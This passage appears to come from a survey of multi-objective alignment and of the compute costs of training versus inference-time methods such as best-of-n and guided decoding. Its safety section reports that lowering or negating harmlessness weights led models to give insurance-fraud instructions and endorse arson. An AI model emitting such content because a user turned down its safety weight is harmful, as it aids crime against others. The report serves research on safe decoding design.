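V_g is the value function for objective g, as in controlled decoding. The method, RMOD, draws 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens, solves for the worst-case weights and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. Suppose one block scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the first block has the higher value. With a small β, the opponent puts all the weight on safety, and RMOD picks the second. The comparison assumes the two scores are on comparable scales, but scores from separately trained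 reward models may not be.

RMOD was tested on dialogue prompts with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and GPT-4o rated each answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The lower of RMOD's two ratings beat the lower of the reference model's two 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for decoding with equal weights and 54.6% for the best model trained on both rewards. With about a thousand prompts, RMOD's lead over equal weights could be due to chance. By the reward models' scores, RMOD kept its advantage with up to ten objectives, but both decoding methods got worse as objectives were added. A model fine-tuned on RMOD's answers reached 57.9% while sampling only one answer per prompt.

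*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for "good enough" on some goals. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward while requiring a minimum for each of the others. The solution has the usual tilted form, with r₁ + Σ_i λ_i·r_i as the reward. Each weight λ_i is zero if the answer already meets the minimum for r_i. Otherwise, it rises until the answer does. The decoder computes these weights itself at every token.

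Suppose two tokens are equally likely under π_ref, with helpfulness values of 1 and 0 and safety values of 0.2 and 0.9. At β = 0.5, using helpfulness alone gives the first token a probability of 88%, and average safety is 0.28. Raising average safety to a floor of 0.5 requires λ = 1.22, which lowers the first token's probability to 57%. The decoder still chooses the less safe token more than half the time because the floor applies only to the average.

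On a safety dataset, with a minimum set for harmlessness, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's, as judged by GPT-4. But MOD scored higher on harmlessness, so the two methods balanced the objectives differently. A fairer test would adjust MOD's weights until it only just met the same minimum.

### Training a model to read the weights

Users can also set the balance in the prompt instead of the decoder. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to follow weights written in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method, MAESTRO, keeps shifting the training towards the weightings on which the model currently performs worst.

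MAESTRO matched or beat two forms of weight merging on most tasks. It took 9 GPU hours to train, compared with 18.5 for rewarded soups and 102 for eleven separately trained models. When the prompt named a pair of objectives that the model had not trained on, its answers still covered four to five times the range of the untrained model's answers to the same prompts. Lee and colleagues did not test MOD, so the comparison with decoding is indirect.

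These results weaken the argument that training must settle on a single compromise. Decoding's remaining advantage is that a scorer can be reused. PAD's reward model steered four other language models without retraining, though it did not raise the average reward on Llama 2.

### Weights that are hard to set, and muddled answers

A weight of 70% on helpfulness has no obvious meaning to most people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that the sliders people set to show how important each objective was to them did not improve a model's predictions of which responses they would reward. Feedback on actual responses was more useful. Even weights fitted to each person's other conversations raised accuracy only from 65.59% to 65.68%, which could be chance.

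Learning the weights from users' choices has worked better in at least one small test. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a program learned the preferences of 28 volunteers from 15 comparisons each. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Part of that gain may come from changes that nearly everyone would like. Giving some volunteers answers tailored to somebody else would separate the effect of those changes from the effect of personalisation.

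The right balance also varies from prompt to prompt. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives an example in which helpfulness and honesty support each other. When a user asked for a script to find credit card numbers in files, the helpful version printed the numbers on screen, the honest one recorded only their locations, and combining the two gave a clear and careful answer. The two objectives conflicted when the question was what Real Madrid's president thought about a player's contract, because the helpful version speculated while the honest one kept to the source.

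Combining objectives can also damage the text. When *EMORL* (2025) combined the logits of several single-objective models, as MOD does, fluency fell to 0.16 and the text became incoherent. Trained controls can have similar problems. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026), 44% of answers contained a repeated four-word phrase before preference training and 72% to 87% did afterwards, depending on the weight given to correctness. The later answers were also two to three times as long, which gives more room for repetition. Selecting among larger pieces of text may help, because one model writes each piece. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) selects among whole reasoning steps and reports a better balance of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness than five other decoding methods.

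### Safety and developers' floors

A user who controls the weight on harmlessness can lower it. When asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, a model guided by PARM gave instructions at a harmlessness weight of zero and refused at a weight of one. At equal weights, it offered ways to avoid getting caught, such as making only accurate claims. This advice is harmless but makes little sense as an answer.

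MOD can go further because its weights, like the λ of decoding-time realignment, can be negative. Shi and colleagues lowered the weight on their safety-tuned model from 0 to −4 and raised the other weight from 1 to 5, so that the two still summed to 1. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about burning down a house.

Developers can let users set tone, length and detail but fix a minimum for safety themselves. SITAlign's minimum is too weak for this because it applies only to the average score, so individual answers can still fall below it. The score may also be wrong. In the test used to choose SITAlign's threshold, GPT-4 judged only about 90% of the answers above it harmless. A stricter design would discard every finished answer below the minimum and apply the user's weights only to the rest. Like other decoding defences,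 this works only while the developer controls the decoder.

### What real users have not yet shown

Reward models or GPT-4 judged nearly all the decoding methods described here, and PAD's users were simulated. Most studies with real people did not test these methods. In *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), participants liked a panel for adjusting tone and length, but several wanted separate settings for each chat. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) gave people sliders and learned their preferences, but steered the model's hidden states rather than guiding decoding. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who asked a model for advice daily for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with it came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised, so a study of user control needs a comparison group that uses an ordinary model.

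*PRISM-X* (2026) comes closest to the necessary design. In it, 530 people who had rated models in an earlier study each compared a base model, one tuned on everyone's preferences, one tuned on their own preferences and one prompted with a summary of those preferences. Researchers could add a decoding method and a model like MAESTRO, and let people set the weights themselves. Each person would then rate answers blind at their own setting, the developer's default and a stranger's setting. The case for letting users set the balance would be strong if people preferred their own setting to the stranger's and a fixed minimum standard of safety held whatever weights they chose. Without that preference, there would be little reason to offer the control.

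## What each approach costs

Training takes more compute at the start, and most inference-time methods take more compute per answer, so the better choice depends on how many answers the model will give and whether anyone is waiting for them.

### The cost of one answer

A pass means running one token through a model. In a model with P parameters, a pass takes about 2P arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The table shows how many passes each method makes per token of the finished answer. It assumes that a reward model or value function is as large as the main model, and it doesn't count passes over the user's message.

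| Method | Passes per token | Extra models in memory | Wait before the first word | Streaming | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 1 | None | Minimal | Yes | Weights, for training |
| System prompt or examples | 1, plus reading the prompt | None | Slightly longer | Yes | Text |
| Best-of-n | 2n | Reward model | Whole answer | No | Text |
| Blockwise best-of-K | 2K | Value function | One block | Block by block | Text, continuing partial answers |
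| SMC with N particles | 2N | Value function | Whole answer | No | Text, continuing partial answers |
| QAlign with m revisions | m to 1.5m | Reward model | All revisions | No | Text, continuing partial answers |
| Token guidance with k candidates | 1 + k | Reward model or value function | Minimal | Yes | Logits |
| Logit arithmetic with a small pair | 1 + 2s | Two small models | Minimal | Yes | Logits |
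| Decoding-time realignment | 2 | One full-size model | Minimal | Yes | Logits |

Proxy-tuning takes the equivalent of 1 + 2s passes of the large model per token, where s is the size of each small model as a share of the large one. With a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, that is 1.2 passes for a 70-billion-parameter model and 2.1 for a 13-billion-parameter one. Blockwise selection with six candidates takes 12 passes and moves the model about as far as best-of-50, which takes 100.

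In a conversation, the user's wait can matter more than the amount of computation. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds to generate, so with best-of-n the user waits at least that long. Blockwise selection with 32-token blocks can show the first block after about 0.6 seconds, plus scoring time.

Time rises more slowly than the number of passes. A GPU generating a single answer spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and it can use each read for several candidates at once. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, timed soft best-of-n as it chose among candidate reasoning steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model on H100 GPUs, going from 4 candidates to 16 raised the time per step by 65%, from 0.57 to 0.94 seconds. With a 14-billion-parameter model on older A100 GPUs, the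 time more than doubled, from 0.83 to 1.82 seconds.

A busy server has less spare capacity, so extra candidates can slow every decoding step and may have to queue (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*). Even when all the candidates run at once, the batch ends only when its longest answer does, and that answer tends to be longer in a larger batch. Small helper models can also take more time than their size suggests. For example, ALIGNBEAM roughly doubled the response time even with one candidate.

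### When training pays for itself

Suppose that training costs F operations and that an inference-time method adds e operations to each query. After N queries the method has added N·e operations. If both approaches give equally good answers, training is cheaper once the number of queries exceeds

N* = F/e

An 8-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 8 billion × 500 = 8 × 10^12 operations to write a 500-token answer. Best-of-16 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model adds 15 more answers and 16 passes through the reward model, or 31 × 8 × 10^12, about 2.5 × 10^14 operations. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as a forward pass because it also computes gradients. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 4.8 × 10^19 operations, so it uses less computation in total than best-of-16 after about 194,000 queries.

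| Inference-time method | Extra operations per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Logit arithmetic, existing pair of 1B models | 2.0 × 10^12 | 24 million |
| Best-of-4, 8B reward model | 5.6 × 10^13 | 860,000 |
| Best-of-16, 1B reward model | 1.4 × 10^14 | 350,000 |
| Best-of-16, 8B reward model | 2.5 × 10^14 | 194,000 |
| Best-of-1,000, 8B reward model | 1.6 × 10^16 | 3,000 |

The last row matters because *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) suggests that best-of-n may need 1,000 to 60,000 draws to compete with the best trained models. If so, training almost immediately saves more compute than it uses.

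When the reward model is as large as the main model, the formula becomes

N* = 3D/(L·(2n−1))

where D is the number of training tokens and L the length of an answer. The size of the model cancels, so a 70-billion-parameter model with an equally large reward model would break even at the same point.

The billion training tokens are an assumption, and real runs vary widely. Reinforcement learning also has to generate its samples, score them and compute their probabilities under π_ref, which roughly doubles the computation per token. Distilling best-of-16 on 100,000 prompts would take less computation and break even after about 113,000 queries. The original run takes 33 hours on one H100 at a realistic training speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second. For a run this small, engineers' time and testing the new model may cost more than the computation. The cost of collecting preferences affects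 the comparison less, since best-of-n also needs them for its reward model.

A service with a million queries a day would reach 194,000 in under five hours. One with a thousand a day would take more than six months, and by then its developers might have switched to a newer base model and have to repeat the training. With best-of-n they could keep the same reward model, although it might be less accurate on the new model's answers.

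### A measured case from image generation

*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) trains a second network that takes the prompt and the partly denoised image as input and produces small LoRA adjustments to the image model's weights. This replaces the reward gradients that methods such as FreeDoM compute for every image. For 1,000 prompts, the paper reports a total of 8.83 hours, including training, compared with 66 hours for FreeDoM and 83 for DyMO, another gradient method.

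These totals appear to mix two image models. The 8.83 hours are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the 66 and 83 hours match the times per image that Xie and colleagues report for FLUX, a slower model. The next table gives totals recalculated from Xie and colleagues' times per image, using the version of HyperAlign that adjusts the weights at every denoising step.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
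| Training HyperAlign | 8 GPU hours | 12 GPU hours |
| One image: HyperAlign | 5 s | 20 s |
| One image: FreeDoM | 120 s | 240 s |
| One image: DyMO | 162 s | 300 s |
| 1,000 images: HyperAlign, with training | 9.4 hours | 17.6 hours |
| 1,000 images: FreeDoM | 33 hours | 67 hours |
| 1,000 images: DyMO | 45 hours | 83 hours |
| Images to break even with FreeDoM | 250 | 196 |
| Images to break even with DyMO | 183 | 154 |

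HyperAlign's advantage is large, but smaller than it appears from the published totals. The published 8.83 hours also apply only to the fastest version, which takes 3 seconds per image and scored below DyMO on three of five automatic quality measures. The version in the table beat DyMO on four of the five.

Training saves time overall after so few images here partly because gradient guidance is slow. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FreeDoM and DyMO take 40 and 54 times as long per image as unguided sampling. Compared with best-of-4, which takes roughly 12 seconds an image, HyperAlign would need about 4,100 images to make up its training time. HyperAlign also takes unusually little time to train. Xie and colleagues list 216 GPU hours for DanceGRPO, a reinforcement learning method. If that figure applies to Stable Diffusion 1.5, DanceGRPO would take less total time than DyMO, including training, after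 about 4,900 images.

### Cheaper selection and guidance

Best-of-n uses most of its computation on answers it throws away. Speculative rejection, the method of Sun and colleagues, abandons weak answers early. It starts with far more answers than one GPU could hold at full length. Just before the new tokens fill the memory, a reward model scores the unfinished answers. The program drops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half, and continues with the rest.

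With Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward for which best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs. GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers to those of best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons, averaged over three models. Best-of-3,840 was preferred to best-of-120 in 63%. The gain was smaller for an instruction-tuned model, whose short answers left fewer chances to reject candidates. Sun and colleagues ran best-of-n with a general-purpose library, so best-of-n's disadvantage might shrink on an optimised server. Speculative rejection scores unfinished answers with an ordinary reward model, a practice that Nikulkov's tests call into question. But it can tolerate more scoring mistakes than token guidance, because it only has to keep a few good candidates out of very many.

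Guided speculative inference, the method of Geuter and colleagues, uses a small model to draft each reasoning step. The small model, π_S, writes n candidates. The large model then computes their probabilities in one parallel pass, which is much faster than writing them. The program chooses among them by soft best-of-n, using the adjusted reward

r(x, y) + β·log(π_ref(y|x)/π_S(y|x))

Tilting π_S by the adjusted reward gives π_S·exp(r/β)·(π_ref/π_S), which equals π_ref·exp(r/β). The distribution of the chosen step therefore approaches the large model's tilted distribution as n grows. If the chosen step's adjusted reward is below a threshold, the large model generates n candidates.

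In tests by Geuter and colleagues, the method took up to 28% less time per answer than soft best-of-n with the large model alone. In one setting with 16 candidates, its accuracy was 3% lower in relative terms. Each model ran on its own GPU, so the method occupied three GPUs instead of two. Running 50% more GPUs for 28% less time takes 8% more GPU time, unless other requests can use the GPUs when they are idle.

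Another way to save compute is to stop drawing answers once one is good enough. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) presents a method that draws answers one at a time and stops when the best score so far is high enough that the average improvement from another draw would not justify the extra compute. The method matched the reward of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer answers.

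Rewind-and-repeat shows the most draws that such rules could save. It matches best-of-40's win rate of 97.6% with 20.5 draws on average, 48.75% fewer. But it requires the exact rank of each answer among all those the model could give. It also has to draw the answers one after another, so the user might wait for twenty answers in turn.

Jacobson and colleagues limit the wait by allowing only two batches. After the first, their program decides whether to draw a second and how large to make it, using the time the first batch took to predict the delay. In simulations, this matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer answers, or 25% fewer if the program knew the exact ranks. The saving varied widely when the simulations also counted delay. When one second counted as much as 10 answers and larger batches took no longer, the weighted total of answers and delay fell by only 0.5%. It fell by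 28.2% when a second counted as much as 100 answers and the delay grew in proportion to the batch. These figures assume that delays vary widely and that the first batch predicts the second one's delay perfectly, which may not hold on a real server.

Guided decoding can save computation by steering fewer tokens. The method in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* steers only the 20% to 80% of positions where the next token is most uncertain. Steering 20% was enough for Qwen3 base models to match or beat heavily tuned versions. A decoder that scores ten candidate tokens at every position with an equally large reward model makes 11 passes per token. Steering one position in five would cut this to about 3.8, including the reward model's passes over the unsteered tokens.

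*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) keeps the total computation fixed but divides it unevenly among blocks. For three blocks, blockwise best-of-K might draw six candidates each, while this method could draw ten, five and three. Early blocks often warrant more candidates because they largely determine whether an answer will be harmful.

### Why falling prices do not decide the matter

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, best-of-16 with its reward model would cost about as much in a year as two or three single answers cost now. But the rate differs between tests.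 *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline for any given score slows, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later.

Cheaper inference makes training cheaper too. Both use similar chips, and both cost less when a smaller model can replace a larger one. A lower price per operation reduces F and e by the same factor, so N* does not change. Reinforcement learning also benefits from faster generation, because the model has to generate samples during training.

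The break-even point would rise if the cost of running models fell faster than the cost of training them. A November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* has capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year and computing capacity growing 2.6-fold, which suggests that this may be happening. If inference costs fell 4.6-fold and training costs fell 2.6-fold, the break-even point for best-of-16 would rise from 194,000 queries to about 342,000.

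### Choosing by cost

Prompting is the cheapest choice when the model can already do what the developer wants and only needs instructions. Best-of-n makes sense for a few thousand queries or for jobs that can run overnight. It can also suit a busy service that needs it only occasionally. If 5% of queries go through best-of-16, training breaks even after about 3.9 million queries in total. Logit arithmetic is economical when a suitable pair of small models already exists and the large model would be expensive to tune. For a chat product with hundreds of thousands of queries that all need the same behaviour, training is usually cheaper than best-of-n, and it lets users read each answer as the model writes it.

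These recommendations rely heavily on counting operations, because few studies measure all the resources that both approaches use. Sun, Geuter, Jacobson and their colleagues measured savings only against other inference-time methods. Xie and colleagues included training time, but they studied images, and their comparison of total resource use relied on automatic measures of quality.

A fair test would give every method the same base model, preference data and total compute budget, including training. Researchers could set the budget for 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million queries and tune each method to it. People would then compare answers generated first with no time limit and then with at most two seconds before the first word. Reporting GPU hours as well as operations would show whether the extra candidates fit into spare GPU capacity.
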